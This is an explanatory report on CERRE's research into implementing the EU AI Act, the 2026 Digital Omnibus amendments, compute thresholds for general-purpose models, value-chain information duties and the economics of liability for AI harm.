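# CERRE's research on the EU AI Act, AI liability and platform regulation

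## CERRE, its authors and the law they write about

The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) is a not-for-profit think tank in Brussels. Since 2010 it has published research on how the European Union regulates energy, transport, telecoms, media and digital technology. Some of that research now covers how the EU should apply its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act, who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and how platform and consumer law should treat AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves to reach a goal such as buying a product.

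Academics write most of CERRE's papers, and each paper presents only its authors' views. CERRE itself has no position on AI liability. This matters because companies with a direct stake in these rules are members of CERRE and help fund the research.

### Members, money and independence

CERRE's members are companies, regulatory authorities and university research centres. Regulators and companies have the same representation and rights in its governance, even when the regulator supervises the company. According to CERRE's *FAQs*, members have "a central role in shaping the think tank's work programme", together with the academics. The management team adopts the research programme after discussions with them, according to CERRE's *About us*.

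CERRE reports that membership fees made up 46% of its revenue in 2024 and that its other source of revenue was contributions to research projects. In an earlier version of the same policy, CERRE (2021) reported that about 40% came from fees and 60% from contributions, and disclosed a €25,000 donation from the search company DuckDuckGo.

Under the policy, organisations that support a project sit on its steering committee, and CERRE names them in the publication. They see the draft before publication and may comment on it. The authors must consider every comment but may reject any of them, and all communication between authors and sponsors goes through CERRE's staff. A senior academic reviews the methods and recommendations, and authors must declare conflicts of interest.

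CERRE holds some of its discussions in public and others in private. CERRE's *AI* (2025), the programme for the launch event of two AI Act papers, lists speakers from Amazon, Booking.com, the IT services company TCS, the Belgian telecoms regulator and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. In September 2026 CERRE held two private "Regulatory Labs", one on addictive design and one on AI agents. A paper with the same title as the addictive design lab followed in late October.

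On its opening page, for example, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) lists Amazon, Microsoft, TCS and the Belgian regulator (under its French initials, IBPT) as supporters, and describes its views as "attributable only to the authors in a personal capacity".

These safeguards protect the text of a paper better than the choice of its subject, in which members have a say from the start. Amazon and Microsoft both sell cloud services and access to AI models, and the paper recommends that the AI Office clarify the duties of firms supplying such inputs, so as not to discourage supply. That would suit both companies. But the paper also singles out cloud platforms that host many models as powerful intermediaries that the Act barely covers, and a cloud company is unlikely to want that attention. The list of supporters is a reason to check the arguments closely,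 but it doesn't show whether they are right.

### The authors and their papers

Three people wrote most of CERRE's 2025 work on the AI Act. Pierre Larouche holds a chair in law and innovation at the Université de Montréal and works on competition law and civil liability. Daniel Schnurr is a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg. Zach Meyers, a former competition and regulatory lawyer, is CERRE's director of research.

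The table lists the main papers on AI, liability and platforms. The 2026 dates come from CERRE's *Publications* and its home page. "DMA" stands for the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that places competition duties on large platforms known as gatekeepers.

| Date | Paper | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, *EU Liability Rules for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* | Liability |
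| 2024 | Bostoen and Krämer, *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* | Platforms |
| 4 February 2025 | Larouche, *Legal Framework for an Effective Implementation of the AI Act* | AI Act |
| 4 February 2025 | Schnurr, *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* | AI Act |
| November 2025 | Meyers and colleagues, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* | AI Act |
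| 24 February 2026 | *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* | Consumer law |
| 25 February 2026 | *DMA Regulatory Interplays* | Platforms |
| 30 April 2026 | *DMA@2: Towards Stronger Governance and Evaluation?* | Platforms |
| 3 June 2026 | *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* | Digital law in general |
| 18 June 2026 | *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* | Data protection |
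| 22 June 2026 | *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* | AI Act |
| 16 July 2026 | *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* | Consumer law |
| 6 October 2026 | Krämer, Ledger and Hermann, *A Framework for Aligning Business Incentives to Protect Children Online* | Platforms |
| 29 October 2026 | *Addictive Design and the EU Digital Rulebook* | Platforms |

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission proposed it in 2021 to regulate AI systems according to their risk. During the negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Large language models are the main example, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

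The Act bans certain practices, which sit at the top of its risk scale. High-risk systems come next and are legal but carry strict duties. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties; for instance, a provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificial. Most other AI systems face hardly any duties.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. One is by being a product that already falls under EU safety law and needs an outside check, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. The other is by serving one of the sensitive purposes listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification.

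The duties then depend on a firm's role. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a bank uses the tool to hire staff. The first company is the provider of a GPAI model, the second is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the bank is a deployer. Meyers and colleagues describe this as a three-layer value chain in which the system provider, in the middle, carries most of the responsibility.

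Before selling the tool, the second company must manage the tool's risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider does this check itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require a check by an outside body. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

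After the sale, the provider has to monitor the tool's performance and report serious incidents to the authorities. The bank has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and report serious incidents as well.

The model company has separate, lighter duties, chiefly to document its model and give firms that build on it the information they need. If the model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

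### Standards, codes and guidelines

Much of the Act's wording is deliberately open. A provider must reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable", and accuracy must be "appropriate", a term Schnurr tries to define in a February 2025 paper. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the law sets the required results and leaves the technical solutions to "industry-driven standards and codes of practice".

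These documents differ considerably in legal weight. European standards bodies draft harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A provider who follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. A code of practice, such as the one for GPAI models that the AI Office finalised in 2025, carries less weight. Providers can rely on it to show compliance, but it creates no such presumption. The Commission's guidelines are not binding. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) note that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

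A company that wants certainty about a high-risk system therefore depends on harmonised standards, and the standards were late.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The delay is the main reason the EU has already amended the Act. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was meant to simplify the law and postpone parts of it. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its preamble attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities.

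| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; the AI Office and national authorities begin enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on sale before August |
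| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses (previously August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products (previously August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt from the high-risk requirements as long as their design does not change significantly. For example, a provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same model after the requirements take effect in December. This spares firms from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid changing the design afterwards, which fits poorly with a law about safety. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final date by which they must comply.

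The amendments also narrow the first route to high-risk status. A component whose sole purpose is convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer has a "safety function" just because it is part of a regulated product. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

Firms trying to work out which classification applies to them have only draft guidelines, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines were still a draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss reviewed the package, after its publication in July, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). No final version appears to have been published by early December. Further guidelines, on how regulated products can comply with both the AI Act and their own safety law, are due by 1 August 2027.

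### Larouche on making the Act work

Larouche's February 2025 paper predates the Omnibus but covers the institutions whose slow start led to the delay. CERRE's *AI Act Implementation Forum* (2025) summarises three findings.

Larouche asks first for a clear account of the "responsible innovation" approach that is supposed to govern dealings between firms and authorities. Meyers and colleagues, who draw on the paper, explain that the Act mostly states principles, which developers are expected to absorb and put into practice in dialogue with public authorities. Under a precautionary approach, by contrast, a firm might have to hold back its product until it had shown it to be safe. A firm that brings a doubtful case to its regulator needs to know whether it will get advice or an investigation, and it cannot learn this from open-textured rules.

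The second finding concerns the documents that fill in the law. Larouche wants the Commission to make a balanced and proper assessment of proposed harmonised standards and codes of practice. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) is more sceptical, warning that heavy reliance on standards and conformity assessments may shift regulatory power to private actors and weaken democratic oversight. Larouche accepts that others will do the drafting, but wants a public check at the end. Whether that is enough depends on how thorough the check is, and the Omnibus has made it less formal for codes. The Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU, though the code's adequacy is still assessed. The European Union justified the change by the codes' limited legal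 effect. That is a fair reason, but providers may still rely on a code that passes the assessment, so the quality of the assessment matters more now that the formal step has gone.

Larouche's third finding is that the EU should prepare for enforcement to split further by sector, and should build better ways of coordinating across borders. The Centre for European Reform (CER)'s *Implementing the AI Act* (2024) similarly warns of fragmentation and inconsistency. Meyers worked at CER before joining CERRE, so the two think tanks' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

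The Omnibus offers better evidence, most of which supports Larouche. It moves machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's separate machinery law, which the Commission must update with equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may lift individual AI Act duties where sectoral law already gives at least the same protection. Both changes should save manufacturers from doing the same work twice, but they should also spread the rules on AI across more laws and leave more authorities to interpret them.

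However, the amendments concentrate some cases in Brussels by giving the AI Office procedures for finding infringements and fining the operators of AI systems within its remit. The maker of an AI-controlled machine, the seller of a hiring tool and a company supervised by the AI Office may therefore each answer to a different authority for a similar fault in similar software.

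## How CERRE's authors would apply the AI Act

CERRE's authors largely agree on how the EU should apply the Act. They want the law to state the results it requires and leave firms to work out how to comply, in dialogue with regulators. They also warn lawmakers against writing today's technology or business structure into the rules.

Meyers and colleagues set out this position most fully in their November 2025 paper on technological neutrality. Under a technologically neutral law, products that do the same job face the same rules, however they work. Such a law should also last longer, and it lets customers rather than the state choose between technologies. Meyers and colleagues accept exceptions, such as when a technology-specific rule is a reasonable proxy for risk or when a more general rule would be too easy to game.

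### Value-chain neutrality

Choosing a technology often means choosing suppliers too. For example, office software does the same job whether it runs on a company's own computers or in the cloud, but the two versions involve different firms. Meyers and colleagues therefore propose "value-chain neutrality", meaning that the law should not favour one arrangement of firms over another without a strong reason, such as making clear who is accountable.

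CERRE's authors cite telecoms law as a warning. A 2002 EU directive defined a communications service as one that mainly carried signals over a network, which suited the phone companies of the time. The authors say internet calling services such as Skype later fell outside the definition, even though many did the same job. This unequal treatment distorted competition until the EU rewrote the definition.

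The AI Act could age in the same way. It is based on a fairly linear chain from model to system to deployer, but a single product may now send each question to whichever of several models will answer it best, and developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Cloud platforms are also hard to place in this chain. Microsoft's catalogue offered more than 1,700 models when the paper appeared. Microsoft is not clearly a distributor, because that role mainly concerns whole AI systems, nor is it clearly the provider of models that other firms developed.

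Meyers and colleagues would still give one firm the main responsibility before a product goes on sale, so that several firms don't have to run the same checks. After the sale, harm may arise in unforeseen ways, and fixed roles give each firm a reason to blame another. They propose "accountability across the value chain" for this phase, under which every firm would have to ensure that the others have the information they need to comply with the law and deal with incidents.

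In *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Meyers (2025) makes an economic case for the same approach. Open terms such as "appropriate" allow the law to require more of firms, without amendment, as better methods become affordable. But investors also need to know what the law will require. A firm might spend heavily on a product it expects to be low-risk, only for the Commission to add that use to the high-risk list. Meyers therefore advises the authorities to be cautious, for now, about using their powers to widen the law.

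These two aims are in tension, because it is harder to predict how a principle will be applied than a rule. Meyers relies on standards and guidelines to make the principles more predictable, but both were late. Meyers and colleagues also concede that general rules can be harder for small firms to apply, so late guidance most hurts the firms that a flexible law is supposed to help.

Meyers also wants industry to have a large say in that guidance, arguing that firms will look for the cheapest effective way to comply. Meyers criticises the Commission for giving civil society a significant role in drafting the code of practice for GPAI models. Industry knowledge is a good reason to let firms propose technical methods, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, since other people bear much of that risk.

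In *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2025) gives an example of a principle that firms could use to judge whether a system's accuracy is "appropriate". The minimum would be the average accuracy of people doing the same task, or of a commonly used non-AI system if that is more accurate. Where other AI systems already do the task, their established performance would also count, but an exceptional recent result would not. A less accurate system could still qualify if its provider proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks. One weakness is that an average can hide which people the errors affect. A hiring tool might match human recruiters overall and still misjudge older applicants more often.

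### Classifying models by training compute

Meyers and colleagues see the clearest breach of neutrality in the rules for GPAI models, which rely on the amount of computation used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, and the Commission introduced the other thresholds in guidelines of July 2025.

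| Training compute | Consequence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | The model probably counts as a GPAI model if it can generate language, or images or video from text | Indication only; the model must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | The model counts as posing systemic risk | Presumption that a provider can rebut only in exceptional cases |
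| Modification using more than a third of the original model's compute | The firm that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version | Indication only |

A firm that doesn't know the original compute instead uses a third of the relevant fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other GPAI model.

Compute rises with both the number of a model's parameters and the amount of training data, so it combines two measures of size in one number. Meyers and colleagues object that size is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. In distillation, a large "teacher" model trains a small "student" to perform comparably at a fraction of the cost. Fine-tuning on well-chosen data can make a modest model very good at one task, and a developer can combine several small specialised models into a system with general abilities.

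Distillation shows the problem most clearly. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another distils it into a model that needs only 10^24. The large model crosses the systemic-risk threshold and the small one doesn't, although it may have inherited some of the same dangerous abilities. If the first company had distilled the model itself, the Commission would have treated the small model as part of the original's life cycle. The legal result therefore depends on who does the distilling. This objection holds even if larger models keep improving, because a good small model has to be distilled from a good large one.

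The best argument for the thresholds is practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), whose argument Meyers and colleagues summarise, point out that compute is objective, that outsiders can verify it and that a developer can measure it early in a model's life. Tests of dangerous abilities come later, and developers and regulators can argue about what the results mean. Compute also correlates with performance, at least for large language models. Heim and Koessler see the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and they accept that it would become less useful if compute stopped correlating with performance.

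The threshold for systemic risk doesn't have to be exact if someone can correct misclassifications. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so it can address dangerous distilled models if it finds out about them. Providers of models above the threshold have a much harder time escaping the classification.

Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a measure that is more neutral and harder to game. It captures how many people a faulty model could affect. But a firm can count users only after release, when harm is harder to prevent, and a model that helps a few people do serious damage might never have many users. User numbers would work better as a second filter than as a replacement. In the longer run, the authors want the AI Office to assess the risks of models directly, which seems feasible as long as only a few companies make the most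 capable ones.

The Commission has been slow to act on the figures. The Act requires it to amend them when technical progress makes this necessary (ai-act-law.eu). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

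The immediate problem is that the threshold may catch too many models, but distillation also lets dangerous ones escape it. Raising the threshold would catch fewer models but let more dangerous ones escape. Better criteria would help with both problems, but the note deferred them.

The one-third test for modified models is harder to defend, because the firm that has to apply it often lacks the information to do so. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), the compliance professionals who wrote *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, advise or work for firms that build on AI models. They warn that such firms may struggle to estimate the compute, and that some modifications that use little compute change a model's risks considerably. They also note that the Commission expects few firms to become model providers in this way.

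### When a changed system counts as new

AI systems built on these models also change after they go on sale. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines the two kinds of change that count as a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, namely an unforeseen change that affects compliance and one that alters its purpose. A customer who makes either change becomes the provider of the modified system, which needs a new conformity assessment. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, a firm does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect, which should limit the cost.

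Schnurr illustrates the rule with a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion as well, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, the new purpose, new kinds of data and new function probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system.

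Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, or retrain it regularly on the past twelve months of applications, which could change how well it performs for some demographic groups. It might use settings provided by the vendor to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Changing the weights leaves the code and training data the same but may change who gets an interview. Or the vendor might replace the underlying GPAI model with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

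A provider that plans for regular retraining and evaluates its effects in the original assessment can usually retrain without a new one. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to draw up the assessment. They also have a reason to list as many future changes as possible, so authorities would need to check that a provider had assessed those changes and not just mentioned them.

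A second example involves four AI systems in a hospital, each from a different vendor. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Its score feeds into a second system, which advises on anaesthetic doses, and a third, which monitors patients on the ward for deterioration and triggers alarms sooner for those at high risk. The fourth uses the ward system's results to help allocate beds. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes the risk score more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system was set up for the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are deteriorating or raise too many alarms, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

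Perhaps no single system has undergone a substantial modification, and Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible. The hospital seems best placed to spot the problem, since it chose to connect the systems and deals with all four vendors. As a deployer, it must already monitor them. But it can act in time only if it knows that the score has changed and which other systems rely on it.

General-purpose systems pose a different problem because they have no original assessment to compare a change against. If a company gives all its staff a general assistant and the hiring team uses it to summarise and compare CVs, it's unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. An AI agent might also enter a high-risk area by itself while pursuing a broader goal. Schnurr asks for guidance on both cases and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

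For systems that do have an assessment, Schnurr wants the AI Office to publish criteria covering new functions that increase risk and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. The criteria would come with lists of changes that do and don't count, like existing EU guidance on medical software. Engineers as well as lawyers should be able to use both. According to CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a summary of Schnurr's work, new duties should follow meaningful changes in risk, not minor technical adjustments.

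Routine updates would normally need no new assessment. This makes sense for a single update, since firms might otherwise avoid improving their products. But a provider could make twenty small changes, none of them substantial, and end up with a very different system. Schnurr therefore suggests that the AI Office consider periodically checking whether accumulated updates amount to a substantial change, while noting the cost to firms. The check should be more than a suggestion, because without it providers could avoid a new assessment by splitting a substantial change into routine updates.

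### Who owes information about inputs

A provider cannot properly assess a system without knowing something about the parts other firms supply. Article 25(4) of the Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier whose model, data, tool or service becomes part of it to have a written agreement. The agreement must set out what information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source inputs are exempt, unless the input is a GPAI model.

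*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) compares two ways companies could share the information. Suppose a hiring tool uses a general-purpose assistant that runs on another company's model. In a bilateral arrangement, the hiring tool's maker has separate agreements with the assistant company and the model company. In a chain-based arrangement, the maker deals only with the assistant company, which collects the necessary information from the model company and passes it on.

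Schnurr acknowledges that the wording of Article 25(4) points towards the bilateral arrangement. But in practice the toolmaker may not know who all the suppliers are. For example, an AI agent may call on an outside search service only while it is running, and the operator of that service may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr therefore prefers the chain, which follows existing contracts.

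Schnurr proposes that a supplier should owe information under Article 25(4) only if it has a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could also use its terms to rule out high-risk uses, unless its conduct showed that it knew of such a use and had accepted it. A supplier with a contract would have to answer only requests for information the provider needs to meet a specific legal duty. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more information the provider could request.

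Agreements would set how suppliers share information according to how sensitive it is. Suppliers would publish general facts about an input, share test results in confidence, and show the most sensitive material, such as details of security weaknesses, only to an authority or a trusted third party. They would also report updates without being asked and answer questions when a provider has a particular concern.

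The proposal would keep high-risk duties from applying to every firm that sells a digital service. It would also suit large suppliers of models and cloud services, including Microsoft, which supported the paper. Its legal basis is fairly weak, since Article 25(4) applies to third parties whose inputs end up in the system and doesn't mention a direct contract. Schnurr relies partly on a phrase in the Act's preamble about inputs that the provider itself incorporates.

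The main risk is that a harmful input enters further up the chain. Suppose the assistant company fine-tuned its product on data bought from a specialist firm, and the data covered few older workers. The data firm has no contract with the toolmaker, so under Schnurr's proposal it would have no obligations to the toolmaker. The assistant company would have to pass on what it knew, but it may never have asked about age. The toolmaker should test the finished product and could find the bias that way. Other faults are harder to find, such as a rare error that another customer has already reported to the data firm.

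Research on AI supply chains supports both sides of this argument. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023), which Schnurr cites, describes a limited "accountability horizon" beyond which a firm may not know who else is involved. This is a good reason not to demand a contract with every supplier, but it also means that a duty confined to direct contracts ends roughly where a firm's knowledge does. Allison and colleagues, whom Schnurr also cites, want processes through which all the firms in a chain can hold one another to account, and Schnurr's limit to direct contracts falls well short of that.

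It also falls short of the principle that Schnurr endorsed with Meyers and Larouche seven months earlier, under which every firm would help keep the others informed. Schnurr recognises part of the problem in the June paper, describing Article 25(4) as "largely silent" on exchanges further up the chain, which would depend on each supplier's own contracts, and asking for guidance on how far along the chain the duties should pass. Schnurr also accepts that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, and that unequal bargaining power may prevent a good agreement. For instance, a small assistant company may not be able to make a large model company answer its questions.

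A modest addition would close much of the gap by requiring any supplier that learns of a serious fault to warn its customers, who would pass the warning on. Warnings would follow existing contracts, as Schnurr wants, and nobody would need to map the whole chain. They would still not reach the hospital's ward system if that system's vendor had no contract with the maker of the risk score, so the hospital would have to relay them.

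The provider of a GPAI model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but it has no specific duty to tell other firms that use the model. The provider of a model below the systemic-risk threshold has no specific duty to report any incident, even a fatal one.

Meyers and colleagues propose a shared database of AI incidents to spread such warnings more widely. They point to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities used in cybersecurity and to an American system for sharing aviation safety data. Firms would report incidents in a standard format. Their trade secrets would be protected, and they would have time to fix a weakness before attackers could learn of it. They would also need assurance that sharing this information with competitors does not break competition law. The public and researchers could see some of the data, and cloud platforms could pass warnings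 on to the firms that use their models.

The authors want industry to set up the AI incident database and the Commission to consider stepping in if it doesn't. Existing ones depend largely on reports from users, which suggests that companies have had little reason to contribute. A firm that reports a fault risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, while others get most of the benefit. A voluntary database would probably miss many of the incidents that other firms most need to know about, unless the Commission made reporting serious incidents compulsory.

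## Who should pay when AI causes harm

The AI Act aims to prevent harm, but it doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation. That depends on liability law, most of which is national. Under fault-based liability, which applies throughout the EU, people usually have to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they may have to pay even if they were careful. The EU has imposed a form of strict liability on producers since 1985, when the Product Liability Directive (PLD) made them responsible for harm from defective products.

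CERRE's main paper on AI liability, *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2021), appeared a month before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It examines whether the existing rules can cope with AI and how new ones would affect the firms that make it and the people who use it. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz conclude that product liability needs an update, but they doubt that AI needs its own general liability regime. Google and Vodafone supported the paper.

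### Where the old rules fall short

Suppose a doctor follows an AI tool's advice and prescribes a drug that harms the patient. To win damages from the doctor, the patient normally has to show that the doctor was careless and that this caused the harm. But the tool is useful because it finds patterns that doctors miss, so it's hard to say when a careful doctor should have overruled it. Buiten and colleagues suggest that a doctor may not be at fault for relying on a certified, widely used tool if its error was not obvious.

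Fault is hardest to establish when a person shares a task with a machine. A fully autonomous system leaves its user little to do beyond maintaining it and using it for the right purpose, but a partly autonomous one needs supervision, and people supervise machines badly. A driver who died in a Tesla in 2018, for example, was playing a game on a phone instead of watching the road.

Victims may also struggle to prove what caused the harm. In 2019 an American house burned down after a robot vacuum cleaner got stuck to a floor heater and caught fire. The vacuum may have been defective because it failed to avoid the heater, or the owner may have been careless to run it there. A bad decision by software may leave no visible malfunction, and it could come from the original programming, later training or something unusual in the room. If different firms supplied the hardware, software and data, the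 victim may not know which one to sue.

Making AI more transparent would help only partly. Courts already rely on experts in cases about medicines that judges don't understand, but even experts may be unable to trace how an advanced AI system reached a particular result. Buiten and colleagues therefore conclude that liability rules have to work for opaque systems.

They also warn that badly designed rules could discourage doctors from using good tools. A diagnostic tool may catch more cancers than a doctor but raise more false alarms. A doctor who dismisses an alarm that proves correct leaves evidence for a lawsuit that would not exist if the doctor had never used the tool. They argue that relying on a proven tool should not expose doctors to more liability than ignoring it.

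### How liability changes a firm's behaviour

Liability compensates victims, but economists also care whether it makes firms take the right precautions. Suppose a product has a 3% chance of causing €100,000 of harm, and a €1,500 test would cut that chance to 1%. The test is worth its cost because it lowers the expected harm by €2,000, from €3,000 to €1,000.

Whether the firm runs the test depends on how often victims can prove their case. The table assumes that running it is enough care to avoid fault-based liability.

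| Chance that a victim can prove the case | Rule | Firm's expected cost without the test | Firm's expected cost with the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Fault-based | €1,200 | €1,500 | No test |
| 40% | Strict | €1,200 | €1,900 | No test |
| 90% | Fault-based | €2,700 | €1,500 | Test |
| 90% | Strict | €2,700 | €2,400 | Test |

At 40%, the firm skips the test under both rules because it expects to escape most of the cost of its carelessness. At 90%, it runs the test under both. In this example, better proof therefore improves safety more than switching rules does.

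The rules still differ in who bears the remaining risk. Even after the test, the product causes €1,000 of expected harm. Under fault-based liability, the victims bear all of it because the firm was careful. Under strict liability, if victims have a 90% chance of proving their claim, the firm expects to pay €900.

Strict liability can give a firm less reason to be careful than fault-based liability if the chance that a victim proves their case is the same under both. At 60%, the firm in the example would test under fault-based liability but not under strict liability, because testing would no longer free it from paying. In practice, the chance would probably be higher under strict liability, since the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. If switching to strict liability raised it from 40% to 80%, the firm would test.

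Buiten and colleagues model a firm that chooses the probability *p* of a failure causing harm *X*, at a cost of *C*(1 − *p*), which rises as the product gets safer. Under strict liability, the firm minimises *pX* + *C*(1 − *p*). Under an idealised fault-based rule, it pays only for risk above the socially best level *p\**, so it minimises (*p* − *p\**)*X* + *C*(1 − *p*). The two sums differ only by the fixed amount *p\*X*, so the firm chooses the same *p* under both rules, spending on safety until another euro would prevent less than a euro of expected harm.

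A court needs much more information to apply the fault-based rule, however. Suppose an AI system fails to stop a data breach that causes €1 million of harm. The best achievable balance of cost and safety was a 1% risk, but the firm ran a 5% risk. Four fifths of the risk was therefore due to its fault, so it should pay €800,000. The court would have to know both percentages to calculate this, whereas under strict liability it would simply award the full €1 million. The paper therefore favours strict liability on practical grounds for rare failures that harm many people at once.

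Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity takes place. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes will give up products whose dangers outweigh their benefits, even if it could not have made them safer. It may also give up some good ones. A self-driving car may prevent accidents that a human driver would have caused, but its maker pays for the accidents that remain and receives little of the benefit to other road users. According to the paper, liability can also encourage innovation, because it rewards safer designs and makes customers more willing to trust them.

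If many victims never claim or can't prove their case, courts could in theory correct the firm's incentives by awarding more to those who win. The paper calculates that if only 60% of victims seek compensation, each should receive about €167 for every €100 of harm. In the invented example, if the victim had a 40% chance of proving the case, the award would have to be €250,000. The PLD compensates actual losses, so making proof easier is more realistic.

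Splitting damages between firms also weakens each firm's incentive to be careful. For example, one firm might make a self-driving car's sensors and another its software. If carelessness by either firm raises the risk of a €1 million accident from 3% to 5%, care by each prevents €20,000 of expected harm. But if the firms split any damages equally, each saves only €10,000 by being careful, so it may skip a precaution that costs €15,000.

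The proposed solution is to charge each firm for the extra risk it creates. After an accident, each would pay two fifths of the harm, or €400,000, which restores the full €20,000 incentive. Together the firms would pay €800,000, less than the harm. But again, courts rarely know the probabilities. Contracts and information duties along the AI value chain may help firms coordinate, but they don't remove this problem.

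### What Buiten, de Streel and Peitz recommend

The paper's recommendations concern who should be liable, how widely new rules should apply and how far the EU should harmonise them.

Producers should carry more of the responsibility than before, because AI shifts control over how a product behaves from users to producers. Buiten and colleagues want the Product Liability Directive (PLD) to cover software however customers receive it. They also want lawmakers to reconsider the principle that producers are not liable for defects that arise after a sale, since producers can now change a product through updates.

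Deciding what makes an autonomous system defective is harder. The paper rejects the idea that any harm proves a defect, because producers would respond by no longer calling their products fully autonomous and by writing long manuals that tell users to supervise them. Waiting for perfect AI could also lead to more deaths than using a system that sometimes fails.

Comparing each mistake with what a careful person would have done is also misleading. A self-driving car might miss a white truck against a bright sky, which most people would see, and still have far fewer accidents overall than human drivers. The authors therefore suggest looking at the failure rate across all systems that run the same algorithm. They acknowledge that a court might then treat every system except the safest as defective.

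To help victims, they would lower the standard of proof and perhaps require producers to disclose evidence. They oppose a general reversal of the burden of proof under the PLD, since it would upset the directive's balance between victims and producers. For medical AI, however, they say it would be prudent to reverse the burden for fault, causation or both. That fits their preference for sector-specific rules, but their reason, that opaque systems make proof difficult, also applies to many other AI products.

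Operators, by which the authors mean the owners and users of AI systems, should remain liable too. They decide when to use a system, can supervise and update it, and benefit from it. "Autonomy labels", modelled on the EU's energy labels, would show how much supervision a product needs and help courts decide whether operators provided it. But the authors would consider strict liability for operators only in particular sectors or uses.

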